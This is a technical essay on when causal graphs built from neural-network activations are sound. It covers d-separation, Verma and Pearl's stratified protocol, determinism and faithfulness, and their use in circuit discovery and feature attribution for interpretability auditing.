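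Neural networks are especially prone to this problem because the input determines every activation. Boege shows that if W is a function of U and also a function of V, then W is independent of U given V and of V given U, and deleting both arrows discards all the information about W. For example, a component in layer 6 of a transformer is a function of the whole residual stream after layer 5. That stream is a function of the stream after layer 4, so the component is too. Testing whether the component depends on each stream given the other would remove both arrows.

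*On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (Wang and Wang, 2017) generalises the problem using Markov boundaries. A Markov boundary of W is a minimal set of variables given which W is independent of all the others. In the copy example, W has two Markov boundaries, {U} and {V}. Wang and Wang prove that testing whether W depends on each variable given all the others keeps only the variables that belong to every Markov boundary, so here it keeps none.

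They also prove that a better score would not help. If we add a tiny amount of noise to U, then V becomes the only Markov boundary, and the arrow from U should score zero. If we add the noise to V instead, U becomes the only boundary, and its arrow should score close to 1 bit. The two noisy distributions are almost identical, so a score computed from the distribution can give both values only if it is discontinuous.

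Circuit discovery also often tests edges separately and then deletes many of them together. In Zhang and colleagues' formula for EAP, the gradients come from the clean prompt, so each edge is scored with all the other edges intact. Keeping only the top-scoring edges then removes thousands of others at once. If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, both can score near zero and be deleted.

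*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a circuit-discovery competition, replaces the usual greedy selection, which relies on local decisions, with an integer linear program that finds the best subset overall. But a linear objective adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent an edge that matters only when another is gone. ACDC is less prone to this problem because it tests each edge with its earlier deletions still in place.

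Knittel and Pfister's score can mislead in a related way. They rank each earlier component by the variance of its own contribution to a neuron, but the variance of a sum also depends on how the contributions vary together. Suppose 100 components each contribute 0.1A and an unrelated component contributes 0.2B, where A and B each have variance 1. Each of the 100 scores 0.01, so the unrelated component, which scores 0.04, outranks them all. But together the 100 contribute 10A, which has variance 100. A list that keeps only the top-ranked parent would leave out almost everything that drives the neuron.

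Their patching test would detect such a case, because it replaces all the omitted components at once. Short lists did well on that test in most layers, so large groups of this kind are probably uncommon in the models they studied. But they report averages over all the neurons in a layer, which could hide a few bad lists.

### Three variables that look unrelated in pairs

Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of the three are independent, as in the earlier example with coin flips, but X and Y together determine Z. An analyst who tests only pairs will draw no edges. The resulting graph implies that all three variables are mutually independent, so it misses the 1 bit of information that X and Y together give about Z.

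This time the analyst has relied on composition, the property that if Z is independent of X and of Y, it is also independent of the pair. Strict positivity doesn't guarantee composition. If Z differs from the exclusive-or of X and Y on a random 10% of inputs, all eight combinations of X, Y and Z can occur and every pair is still independent, but X and Y together provide 0.53 bits about Z. Boege notes that composition holds for variables that are jointly normal. Activations that a network cuts off at zero are not normal, so this result gives little reassurance.

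Something similar could easily happen with language. Suppose one feature is active when a sentence contains a negation, another when it contains an unfavourable word, and a third when the sentence is critical. "Bad" and "not good" are critical, while "good" and "not bad" are not, so the third feature is the exclusive-or of the other two. If the first two are independent and each is active in half the sentences, counting how often two features are active together will show no relation between either of them and the third.

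*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds a graph from such counts. Its features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It marks a feature as present in a sentence if the feature's strongest activation there exceeds a threshold, counts how often features appear together, and keeps each feature's strong neighbours. The graph is meant to show what a feature tends to appear with, and pair counts are a reasonable way to find that out. But it would be a mistake to treat a missing edge as evidence of independence.

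Testing all the predictors together doesn't help if the test is linear, as in CircuitLasso, because Z is uncorrelated with both X and Y. Intervening would reveal both edges, unless the increases and decreases in Z cancel when averaged. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) avoids this cancellation across examples by adding up absolute scores.

Wang and Wang simulated a response variable that had ten candidate parents and usually equalled the exclusive-or of two of them. Two other candidates were copies of that exclusive-or with 5% errors. Testing candidates one at a time would select the copies and reject both of the bits that the response actually depends on. An algorithm that assumes composition did much worse than one that doesn't at deciding whether the response had a single Markov boundary.

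### Explanations that use different orders

Let A be a fair bit, B a copy of A with a 10% chance of being flipped, and C a copy of B with a separate 10% chance of being flipped. The true graph is A → B → C. Suppose three analysts each explain a different variable, using whichever of the other two help predict it.

- A's list is B, because C adds nothing once we know B.
- C's list is B, because A adds nothing once we know B.
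- B's list is A and C. When A and C agree, B matches them about 99% of the time, and when they disagree, B is equally likely to match either.

All three lists are correct. Joining them gives arrows in both directions between A and B, and between B and C, so the graph has loops and the usual d-separation rule doesn't apply. One way to remove the loops is to keep only the arrows into B, perhaps because B is the component of interest. This leaves A → B ← C, in which B is a collider, so the graph implies that A and C are independent, but they agree 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits of mutual information. The graph also misses the one independence that holds, between A and C given B.

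Of the four ways to keep one arrow from each pair, only the collider gives an unsound graph. It is unsound because B's explanation depends on C, but C's own explanation, which depended on B, has been thrown away.

A graph can contain this error without ever having had a loop to warn the analyst. The post *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal* works through a table of weather records and builds a graph by taking the variables in a chosen order and finding the smallest sufficient set of parents among the earlier ones. It does this for two orders, with these results:

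| Variable | Parents in the order wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain | Parents in the order rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Wet sidewalk | none | rain, sprinkler |
| Sprinkler on | wet | none |
| Slippery sidewalk | wet | wet |
| Rain | wet, sprinkler | none |

Each column gives a graph that represents the data correctly. But suppose somebody combines the list for the wet sidewalk from the first column with the other lists from the second. Each list is still correct for the order it came from, and the joined graph has no loops. Its only arrow runs from wet to slippery, so it implies that rain is unrelated to whether the sidewalk is wet. "None" in the first column meant only that no variable came before "wet", which the joined graph doesn't show.

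Most methods for network components avoid this error by choosing parents only from earlier steps of the computation. The risk is greatest for features in the same layer, because the computation doesn't order them. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* comes closest to the error, because it picks neighbours separately for each feature in a layer and then makes the edges symmetric. The graph contains no colliders as long as its edges have no direction, but a reader who turned the edges around one feature into arrows pointing at it would introduce the false independence.

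Meherab and colleagues' concept graphs also join features from one layer, but their method fits all the lists together and penalises loops. In the example with A, B and C, coded as −1 and 1, the best linear fit has a total squared error of 1.72 for the chain and 2.22 for the collider. The higher error is evidence against the collider, the false graph, that separate fits would not provide.

### SHAP scores and the extra edge

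A graph can also misrepresent the model by including an extra edge. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines SHAP, a popular way of dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. For each input, SHAP averages how much revealing it changes the expected prediction, across every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

The paper compares SHAP with a "model dependency graph", which has an edge from an input to a forecast if the forecast depends on that input given all the others. It proves that thresholding SHAP scores can produce a different graph. The proof uses a series in which each value depends on the one before, x₂ = δx₁ + noise, and a model that forecasts αx₂. Because x₁ affects the forecast only through x₂, the dependency graph has no edge from x₁ to the forecast.

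If both values have mean zero, revealing x₁ first changes the expected forecast by αδx₁, because x₁ helps to predict x₂. Revealing x₁ after x₂ changes nothing. The SHAP score of x₁ is the average of these two changes, αδx₁/2, so any threshold below the score's typical size produces a false edge.

This calculation works only if SHAP fills in hidden inputs using what the revealed ones imply about them. KernelSHAP, a common implementation, normally fills them in from background data without using that information. Revealing x₁ then doesn't change the values used for x₂, so x₁ scores zero. According to the proof sketch, both variants fail on this example, but in the paper's own experiment x₁ gets a KernelSHAP score of 0.00. KernelSHAP does disagree with the dependency graph on another model, f₃, which the paper tests on data where x₂ is exactly δx₁. The table shows the scores for x₁, including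 those from ShapTime, a version of SHAP for time series, and from Dynamask, FIT and WinIT, which replace an input with more realistic values.

| Model | Edge from x₁ in the dependency graph? | KernelSHAP | ShapTime | Dynamask | FIT and WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = βx₂ | no | 0.00 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁ | yes | 0.42 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) | no | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

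Whether KernelSHAP is wrong about f₃ depends on what a missing edge means. The term in brackets is zero on all data that occur, so the paper counts the edge as spurious. But changing x₁ while keeping x₂ fixed changes the forecast. By the functional standard, x₁ is therefore a parent of the forecast, and KernelSHAP is right to include it.

For an auditor, an extra edge is still a safer mistake than a missing one. FIT and WinIT miss the real edge in f₂, giving it a score of zero. The paper nevertheless considers these methods and Dynamask the most promising starting point, because they never give a nonzero score to an edge that the dependency graph lacks.

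Methods that measure how the expected forecast varies with x₁ alone can also miss a real edge, through the kind of cancellation that makes a graph unfaithful. According to the paper, these methods' score for f₂ is proportional to |βδ + γ|, which is zero if γ = −βδ.

In the dependency graph for the data where x₂ is exactly δx₁, the paper draws an edge from x₂ to the forecast and none from x₁. But x₁ determines x₂, so the forecast is also independent of x₂ given x₁. Applied strictly, the paper's definition therefore removes both edges, which implies that the forecast is unrelated to its inputs, just as with the two copies of a bit.

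## Which order and conditioning make the joined graph sound?

The false graphs in the previous section all combined independences that were true separately but did not hold together. Verma and Pearl's stratified protocol prevents this by specifying what each variable's list of parents has to rule out. It has three steps:

1. Put all the variables in a single order.
2. For each variable, choose a set of its predecessors such that, given this set, the variable is independent of all its other predecessors taken together.
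3. Draw an arrow to the variable from every member of the set, and no other arrows into it.

The set chosen in step 2 is the variable's list. Step 2 never fails, because the set of all predecessors always qualifies: it leaves no predecessors to rule out. Shorter lists give more missing edges.

Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a paper first published in 1988, give an example with five variables. (This is Dan Geiger, not the Geiger of *Causal Abstraction*.) If we call the variables A, B, C, D and E, in that order, the lists are:

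- B's list is A, which rules nothing out because B has no other predecessors.
- C's list is A, so C is independent of B given A.
- D's list is B and C, so D is independent of A given B and C.
- E's list is D, so E is independent of A, B and C given D.

The resulting graph is the four-component graph from earlier with the edge D → E added. Only three of the lists give an independence statement, but five variables allow 285 of them, counting every choice of two groups of variables and a third to condition on. To use the graph, we need to know which of the others follow from these three.

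### The semi-graphoid axioms

Write X ⊥ Y | Z for "X is independent of Y given Z", where the letters stand for groups of variables with no members in common and YW means Y and W together. Verma and Pearl use four rules for deriving new independences from old ones:

- **Symmetry:** X ⊥ Y | Z implies Y ⊥ X | Z. If Y gives no information about X, then X gives none about Y.
- **Decomposition:** X ⊥ YW | Z implies X ⊥ Y | Z. If Y and W together give no information about X, then Y alone gives none.
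- **Weak union:** X ⊥ YW | Z implies X ⊥ W | ZY. If Y and W together give no information about X, then W still gives none after we learn Y.
- **Contraction:** X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | ZY together imply X ⊥ YW | Z. If Y gives no information about X, and W gives none after we learn Y, then the two together give none.

These are the semi-graphoid axioms, and every probability distribution obeys them. For example, contraction holds because its two premises give P(x | z, y, w) = P(x | z, y) = P(x | z).

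Contraction resembles the intersection property, which failed for two copies of a bit. Intersection has the premise X ⊥ Y | ZW where contraction has X ⊥ Y | Z. Under intersection, Y can be unnecessary for predicting X because we know W, while W is unnecessary because we know Y, but contraction requires Y to be unnecessary before we know W.

In the five-variable example, the axioms show that E is independent of A given B and C:

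1. E's list gives E ⊥ ABC | D, and weak union turns this into E ⊥ A | BCD.
2. D's list gives D ⊥ A | BC.
3. By symmetry and contraction, these two combine into A ⊥ DE | BC.
4. By decomposition, A ⊥ E | BC.

Neither the explanation of D nor that of E contains this statement. If A tracks an applicant's postcode and E is the output, an auditor learns from it that the postcode component gives no information about the output beyond what B and C provide.

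### What d-separation guarantees

Verma and Pearl prove that d-separation in a protocol's graph gives exactly the independence statements that follow from its lists by the axioms. If the lists are correct, every one of these statements is true, so the graph is sound.

The proof of soundness adds the variables one at a time. A graph of one variable is trivially sound. Suppose the graph over all the variables except the last, N, is sound. Because N comes last, no arrows leave it. Take any independence statement that d-separation gives in the full graph, and call its conditioning set Z.

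- **N does not appear in the statement.** Adding a node cannot block a path, so the smaller graph already gave this statement, and it is true.
- **Z separates X and N from Y.** None of N's parents can be in Y, because the arrow from that parent to N would be an open path. Let P be the parents of N that are in neither X nor Z. Z must separate P from Y too, since any open path from Y to P would continue to N. So the smaller graph gives Y ⊥ XP | Z. From N's list, decomposition and weak union give N ⊥ Y | XPZ. Contraction combines the two into Y ⊥ XPN | Z, and decomposition removes P.
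- **Z and N together separate X from Y.** N is a collider on any path that passes through it, so conditioning on N can only open paths, and Z must separate X from Y without it. Z must also separate at least one side, say Y, from N. Otherwise conditioning on N would join an open path from X to an open path from Y. The previous case then gives Y ⊥ XN | Z, and weak union gives Y ⊥ X | ZN.

This proof does not use the intersection property, so it does not require every combination of values to be possible. It therefore applies to a neural network's activations, even though the input determines all of them.

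Geiger and Pearl add that no sound rule could derive more independences from the same lists than d-separation does. For any independence statement that d-separation does not give, they construct a distribution in which all the lists are correct and the statement is false. They also show that one distribution can make all such statements false at once.

These guarantees require the lists to follow a common order. Geiger and Pearl warn that the question of what follows from an arbitrary collection of independences may be undecidable. Studený's *Conditional independence relations have no finite complete characterization* (1992), cited in *Causal models have no complete axiomatic characterization* (2008), refuted the conjecture of the time that the four axioms were enough for any collection. So someone with correct explanations that don't follow a common order has no finite set of axioms that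 derives all their consequences.

An auditor who receives only the finished graph can recover the lists from it. *A graph-separation theorem for quantum causal models* (2014) describes the procedure, which is to choose any order that agrees with the arrows and write down, for each variable, that it is independent of its other predecessors given its parents. The auditor then has one statement to check per component, and if all of them are true, so is every independence implied by d-separation in the graph.

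Both 1988 papers also describe a stronger rule, ID-separation, for variables that are exact functions of their parents. Under this rule, the conditioning set also blocks a path if it determines the value of some node on the path. Suppose component H is a function of U, and two later neurons each depend on H and on unrelated noise. Conditioning on U fixes H, so the neurons are independent given U. D-separation does not imply this independence because H is not in the conditioning set. But ID-separation is only safe if the listed parents determine the component exactly, so it is not safe when the list includes only the component's largest contributors.

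### The copy example under the protocol

In the copy example, U, V and W are the same fair bit. With the order U, V, W, the list for V must contain U. W's list can be U alone or V alone, because either one determines W. It cannot be empty, because W is not independent of U and V together. The protocol therefore allows the chain U → V → W and the fork V ← U → W, and both are sound.

In the chain, the edge U → W is missing because V is on W's list of parents. If an analyst later removes V, on the equally correct grounds that V adds nothing given U, U has to go back on the list. A missing edge is therefore justified only given the parents that remain.

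*Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (Lam, Andrews and Ramsey, 2022) describes two rules for choosing parents that earlier work had not distinguished. Verma and Pearl's rule gives each variable a minimal list of parents, meaning a sufficient list that contains no smaller sufficient list. The edge-by-edge rule draws an arrow to a variable from each predecessor it depends on given all its other predecessors. The two rules give the same graph whenever intersection holds. When intersection fails, as it does for the copies, only Verma and Pearl's rule is guaranteed to give a sound graph.

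An analyst can find a minimal list by starting with all the predecessors and removing them one at a time. A predecessor can be removed if the variable is independent of it given the others still on the list. By contraction, the list remains sufficient after every removal. Once no single member can be removed, weak union implies that no group can be removed either. In the example with the copies, U is removed because V is still on the list, and V then has to stay. ACDC has a similar safeguard against removing both, but EAP does not.

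Building the list from nothing is riskier. If W is the exclusive-or of two independent bits, a search that adds one informative predecessor at a time stops with an empty list. Starting from the full list avoids this but is harder with real data. For a late neuron in GPT-2 Small, the first test would have to condition on tens of thousands of components. Lam and colleagues note that statistical tests of conditional independence are error-prone even in ordinary causal discovery.

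### Different orders give different missing edges

The protocol works with any order, but the order affects which edges are missing. In the earlier example, X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is their exclusive-or. The order X, Y, Z gives X → Z ← Y, with no edge between X and Y. The order X, Z, Y gives X → Y ← Z, with no edge between X and Z, and the order Y, Z, X gives Y → X ← Z, with no edge between Y and Z. All three graphs are sound, and they stay sound if we flip Z at random on 10% of inputs. But the graph with all three edges missing is false.

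Other orders hide independences. Take the earlier numerical example, B = A + U₁, C = A + U₂ and D = B + C + U₃. Minimal lists give the following results for its 24 possible orders:

| Pairs without an edge | Number of orders | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A and D; B and C | 4 | A, B, C, D |
| A and D | 8 | D, B, C, A |
| none | 12 | A, D, B, C |

Half of the orders give a complete graph. In the order A, D, B, C, for instance, D needs an arrow from A because B and C, which would make A unnecessary, come later. C then needs an arrow from B because D, a collider between them, comes earlier in the order. Two analysts who choose different orders could therefore disagree about whether an edge is missing, even with the same data and no errors.

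Verma and Pearl prove that the graphs from all protocols together display every independence in the distribution. For any true statement X ⊥ Y | Z, they put Y and Z first in the order, then the members of X one by one, and everything else last. Each member of X is independent of Y given Z and the earlier members of X, so the graph needs no arrow from Y to X and displays the statement. The full set of graphs is far too large to use, because n variables allow up to n! × 2^(n(n−1)/2) protocols, or about 10²⁰ for ten variables. Every d-separation in each graph corresponds to a true independence, but the exclusive-or example shows that an auditor cannot combine missing edges from several graphs into one.

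When the order is unknown, some algorithms search for one whose graph has the fewest edges. An exhaustive search considers n! orders, which limits it to about nine variables in practice. Lam and colleagues' faster method handles at least 100. These searches find a graph with the same d-separations as the true graph only if all the graphs with the fewest edges share the same d-separations. The exclusive-or violates this condition because its three graphs tie at two edges each. A neural network's components have a known order of computation, so this search is unnecessary.

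### The Frankenstein rule

Researchers may still want to combine parent lists from different graphs, because different teams or methods explain different components. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, give a rule for this, which they call the Frankenstein rule. It has two conditions:

- The distribution satisfies both graphs, which means that both are sound for it.
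- At least one order of the variables agrees with both graphs, so that no arrow in either goes from a later variable to an earlier one.

Under these conditions, we can take each variable's incoming arrows from either graph, and the combined graph is also sound. The same holds for three or more graphs that share an order.

This works because, in a sound graph, each variable is independent of its other predecessors given its parents, for any order that agrees with the arrows. The parent lists in both graphs are therefore valid choices for a single protocol with the shared order, and so is any mixture of them.

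The rule only allows us to take a node's whole list of parents from one graph. The chain U → V → W and the fork V ← U → W share the order U, V, W, so we can take W's parents from either the chain, where its only parent is V, or the fork, where its only parent is U. But if we kept only the parents the two graphs share, W would have none, and the joined graph would be false.

The order condition rules out the false graph from the weather data in the previous section. One of the graphs being joined has an arrow from the wet sidewalk to the sprinkler and the other has the reverse, so no order agrees with both. The condition also rules out combining the three exclusive-or graphs into an empty one.

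The post's example combines two graphs of five variables, and a distribution can satisfy both. For instance, if all five variables are independent of one another, their distribution satisfies every graph, including these two. Reber had argued in the comments that no distribution could satisfy both, because the right-hand graph implies that X₁ is independent of X₄ given X₅ and the left-hand graph does not. But the absence of a d-separation in a graph does not imply that the variables are dependent. Reber accepted the example of five independent variables, and the objection does not affect the rule.

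A more practical limitation is that both graphs must contain the same variables. Suppose C = B + M, where B and M are independent. In a graph of only B and C, C's list correctly contains only B. If M is added before C, C's list must include M too. So adding a component means retesting the lists of all later components.

Wentworth and Lorell's stitching rule joins graphs that only partly overlap. Suppose one graph covers the groups of variables X and Y, and another covers Y and Z. The rule requires that X and Z be independent given Y, that some order of the variables agree with both graphs, and that no variable in Y have parents in X in one graph and parents in Z in the other. In the joined graph, variables in X keep their parents from the first graph, and variables in Z keep theirs from the second. A variable in Y keeps its parents from the graph where it has parents outside Y, or from either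 graph if it has no parents outside Y.

In a transformer, the residual stream is a natural place to apply this rule. Once we know the whole stream after layer 6, at every position in the text, earlier activations tell us nothing more about later ones. One team could therefore explain the layers through layer 6 and another the layers after it. If the teams shared only a few features of the stream, they would have to show that those features captured everything the earlier activations tell us about later ones.

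The post also mistakenly said at first that we can freely reorder a group of nodes if every pair in it has an edge. In A → C ← B, for example, B and C form such a group. Reversing B → C gives A → C → B, which implies that A and B are independent given C. This can be false because C is a collider in the original graph. Placing C before B would give B the list A and C, which adds an arrow from A to B. The corrected post says that free reordering is safe if no arrows enter the group from outside.

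### Applying the protocol to network components

Nobody seems to have applied a stratified protocol directly to the components of a neural network. Applying it there is a short inference from Verma and Pearl's theorem, which holds for any distribution, including that of recorded activations. Knittel and Pfister come closest. They choose each neuron's parents from earlier parts of the network, so the parent lists fit a common order of layers. But they test whether a list reproduces the neuron's behaviour well, while the protocol requires the neuron to be independent of everything left off the list.

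Components in the same layer can go in any order, but the protocol also requires each one to count as a predecessor of those after it. This is easy to overlook when an explanation considers only earlier layers. Suppose neurons F and G are in the same layer, with F = A + P and G = B + P, where A, B and P are independent and the graph has no node for P. P could be an attention output that the method does not represent.

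If we compare F and G only with earlier nodes, F's list is A and G's list is B, and both are correct. But the joined graph wrongly implies that F and G are independent given A and B. Once we know A and B, we can infer P from either neuron and therefore determine the other. With the order A, B, F, G, the protocol would put A, B and F on G's list. The edges A → G and F → G do not correspond to any connection in the network, but without them the graph would be false.

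An unexplained component should have edges from all its predecessors, because leaving any out requires evidence. Existing methods often give such components no incoming edges, as with the error nodes in attribution graphs. Drawing all these edges adds a lot to the graph, but it does not invalidate the missing edges elsewhere.

A graph built by following the protocol perfectly might still not describe the computation. Suppose the network's whole input is one node at the start of the order. The input determines every activation, so each component is independent of its other predecessors given the input, and every list can consist of the input alone. If they all do, the joined graph is sound, but its only arrows run from the input to each component. An auditor would find no edge from the postcode component to the output, even in a network where changing that component changes every decision.

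## Do the graph's independences show which component computes from which?

A graph whose only arrows run from the input to each component is sound for every network, so soundness alone cannot show which component computes from which. The smallest example is a network with an input X and two components, A = f(X) and B = g(A). The input-only graph is sound without an edge from A to B because X determines both components, yet changing A changes B.

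### Two networks with the same recordings

Suppose X is the roll of a die, A sorts the rolls into three groups, and B is 1 for a roll of 5 or 6. One network, the chain network, computes B by checking whether A is 2. Another, the fork network, computes B by checking whether X is above 4, without using A. The last two columns of the table show B after we set A to 2.

| X | A | B in both networks | B in the chain network, A set to 2 | B in the fork network, A set to 2 |
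|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary runs the two networks produce identical values, so no statistical test on recorded activations can distinguish them, however many runs it covers. They produce different values only when A has a value that doesn't match X.

As with the copied bits, the stratified protocol accepts two minimal graphs, the chain X → A → B and the fork A ← X → B, whichever network produced the data. Preferring the graph with fewer edges doesn't help, because both have two, and in other cases it can favour the wrong graph. If a network computed A₁ and A₂ from X and then B from both, the graph of its computation would have four edges and the input-only graph would have three.

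The input-only graph comes from substituting one function into another, so that B = g(A) becomes B = g(f(X)). *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) uses this step under the name deterministic propagation. The children of a deterministic node lose their arrow from it and gain arrows from its parents. This is harmless for calculating probabilities. But repeating it for every component turns any network's graph into the input-only graph, which does not show the intermediate steps an auditor wants to see.

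The ambiguity arises because X fixes A exactly. If A also depended on a second die that is not in the graph, A would still vary once we knew X. In the chain network, B would vary with A, so the fork would be unsound. But this dependence would not show that B computes from A, because a network in which the second die feeds B directly could also produce it.

### Does determinism break d-separation?

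*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post on choosing between circuits, states that "Determinism breaks d-separation" because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. It concludes that no faithful graph exists over a network's activations. This is partly right, but it conflates soundness with faithfulness.

The proof that a protocol's graph is sound also holds for deterministic variables. *Causality and Semantic Separation* proves, without using probability, that d-separation is equivalent to a condition on how values propagate through the functions in a graph.

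Faithfulness fails in the die example. X is independent of B given A, and A is independent of B given X. Two nodes joined by an edge can never be d-separated, so a faithful graph would have no edge between B and either X or A. B would then have no edges, and the graph would falsely imply that B is independent of the roll. The chain and the fork each express a different one of the two independences, but no sound graph can express both.

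*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy copy of the mean. It concludes that deterministic relationships generally rule out a faithful graph. The post's claim is too strong because there are exceptions. If A and B are independent coin flips and C = A + B, the graph A → C ← B is faithful, although C is an exact function of A and B. Faithfulness fails when two different sets of nodes each contain all the relevant information about a third, which routinely happens once a graph includes the whole input or a whole layer.

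The failure does little harm to someone reading a sound graph, but much more to algorithms that search for a graph. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, describe a classic search algorithm called PC. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. On data from the die example, it would delete both of B's edges, the same error as with the two copies of a bit. For this reason, Sani and colleagues assume that none of the features they analyse determines another.

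### A stronger rule for exact functions

A component that is an exact function of its parents satisfies more independences than the protocol requires, because given its parents it is independent of every other variable, including later ones. Geiger and Pearl's ID-separation uses these extra independences. In 1990, Geiger, Verma and Pearl published a version now known as D-separation, with a capital D.

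The rule first works out everything that the conditioning set determines. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) gives the procedure: start with the conditioning set, add every deterministic node whose parents are all in the set, and repeat until there is nothing to add. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, states a modern form of the blocking rule that also covers systems with feedback. In a graph without loops, a path is blocked if either of these holds:

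- some node on the path that is not a collider, possibly one of the two ends, is in the enlarged set;
- some node on the path is a collider, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in the original conditioning set.

Mooij proves that every independence found this way is real if the variables without parents are independent of one another and every other variable is a function of them.

In the chain X → A → B, conditioning on X determines A and then B. Both ends of the path A → B are in the enlarged set, so under the rule A and B are independent given X. Conditioning on A blocks the path from X to B as usual. The chain now implies both independences, while the fork still implies only the one given X. The chain is more informative, but it doesn't show that B computes from A, because the fork network has the same distribution and a chain drawn for it would also pass every test.

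Garrabrant and colleagues say that even D-separation misses the independence of a mean and its noisy copy given the full list of numbers. This is true only if the nodes at the ends of a path can't block it, since the edge from the mean to the copy has no nodes in between. Mooij lets end nodes block a path, and Geiger and Pearl's 1988 definition excludes any active path with a determined node on it. *Bayes-Ball* also states as a proposition that whatever the conditioning set determines is independent of everything given that set. If end nodes count, D-separation does find the independence, because the list determines the mean.

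The test in *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* gives the same answers by redrawing the graph for each independence it checks. It applies deterministic propagation to every deterministic node outside the conditioning set, then checks for ordinary separation. It turns the chain into the fork when testing A and B given X, but keeps the chain when testing X and B given A.

Independences that come from determinism can disappear when somebody intervenes. If an experimenter sets A at random in the chain network, X no longer determines A, and A and B become dependent given X. Something similar happens in Mooij's main example, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Once the water level settles, the outflow through the drain must equal the inflow, so it is independent of the drain's size. But if somebody cuts down the side of the tub so that it overflows at a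 fixed height, the outflow through the drain is proportional to the drain's size in Mooij's equations.

### Structural independence in factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space, whose possible outcomes are all the combinations of values of separate factors, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ. A probability distribution fits the space if the factors are independent under it. Every variable is a function of the factors, so a deterministic variable needs no special treatment.

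The history of a variable V given an event C, written H(V | C), is the smallest set J of factors that meets two conditions:

- within C, the factors in J determine V;
- within C, any values of the factors in J can occur with any values of the other factors.

V and W are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z of Z, H(V | z) and H(W | z) share no factor. The main theorem is that this holds if and only if V and W are independent given Z under every distribution that fits the space.

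Take two coins as the factors, and let S be their exclusive-or. The history of the first coin is {1} and the history of S is {1, 2}. They overlap, so the two are not structurally independent. They are statistically independent if the second coin is fair, but a biased second coin makes them dependent, as in the earlier example. (The paper makes the first coin unfair instead, which would leave the independence intact.)

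The second condition matters when we learn something that links the factors. Suppose we know that the coins match. The first coin still determines itself, but it can no longer be 0 while the second coin is 1. Both coins now have the history {1, 2}, which correctly makes them dependent.

In the die example, the roll is the only factor. Given X, nothing varies, so A and B both have empty histories and are structurally independent. Given A, B is constant, so its history is empty and B is structurally independent of X. With nothing given, all three variables have the history {1} and are dependent. The factored space represents this full set of independences and dependences, which no graph can do under ordinary d-separation.

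But the framework represents the chain network and the fork network identically, because B is the same function of the roll in both. It does define an order, called structural time, in which V comes before W if W's history contains all of V's history and more. In the die example the histories are equal, so none of X, A and B comes before another. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that structural time matches the ancestor relation when they build the space from a graph. Their construction gives every node at least one random factor of its own, which the components of an ordinary network do not have.

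Applying the framework to a language model also requires splitting the input into independent factors, and natural text does not come already split that way. If the whole prompt is a single factor, every history is either {1} or empty, and two components are structurally independent given Z only if, for each value of Z, at least one of them is constant. A template with several independently filled slots would give more useful factors.

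With such a template, a researcher could look for accidental independences by changing how often each filler appears. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an independence is structural if it holds throughout even a small neighbourhood of distributions that fit the space.

### Functional parents

The chain and fork networks differ in their functional parents. An input is a functional parent of a component if changing that input alone changes the component's value in at least one allowed setting of the other inputs. If X and A can take any combination of values, B's only functional parent is A in the chain network and X in the fork network.

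Call a set of inputs sufficient if it determines the component's value. When every combination of input values is allowed, the functional parents are the unique smallest sufficient set:

1. No sufficient set can leave out a functional parent. Some change to that parent alone changes the component's value, so two settings that agree on every other input give different values.
2. The functional parents are themselves sufficient. Take two settings that agree on all of them, and turn one into the other by changing the remaining inputs one at a time. None of these changes affects the component, so its value is the same in both settings.

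Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that histories are unique by showing that the intersection of any two sufficient sets is also sufficient.

The second step requires every intermediate setting it passes through to be allowed. The recorded data contain only 6 of the 18 combinations of X and A, because each roll occurs with only one value of A. On those six, the sets {X} and {A} are each sufficient to determine B, and they share no members, so the smallest sufficient set is no longer unique.

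Comparing recorded runs that differ in only one input gives an even worse answer. No two runs have the same X and different values of A, so A never changes alone. X can change alone, for example from 1 to 2, but B never changes when it does. Neither input would count as a functional parent of B, so B would again appear unrelated to both.

Adding one combination, a roll of 1 with A = 2, is enough to tell the two networks apart, because B is then 1 in the chain network and 0 in the fork network. Neither network produces this combination by itself, so someone has to work out B's value from the weights or create the combination by intervening.

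Functional parents also depend on which components are nodes. If we remove A from the graph of the chain network, X becomes a functional parent of B. A "direct" influence is therefore one that doesn't pass through any other node in the graph.

### When a common source is missing from the graph

When two components read from a source the graph leaves out, as neurons F and G did in the previous section, an ordinary directed graph must either be unsound or include an arrow that doesn't correspond to any connection in the network.

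Statisticians use a two-headed edge, A ↔ C, for this situation. It means that A and C are dependent because of some unmeasured common source, and that neither causes the other. Graphs with such edges use different marks for independence and for the absence of causation. A missing edge represents an independence, and an arrowhead pointing at A means that A does not cause the component at the other end.

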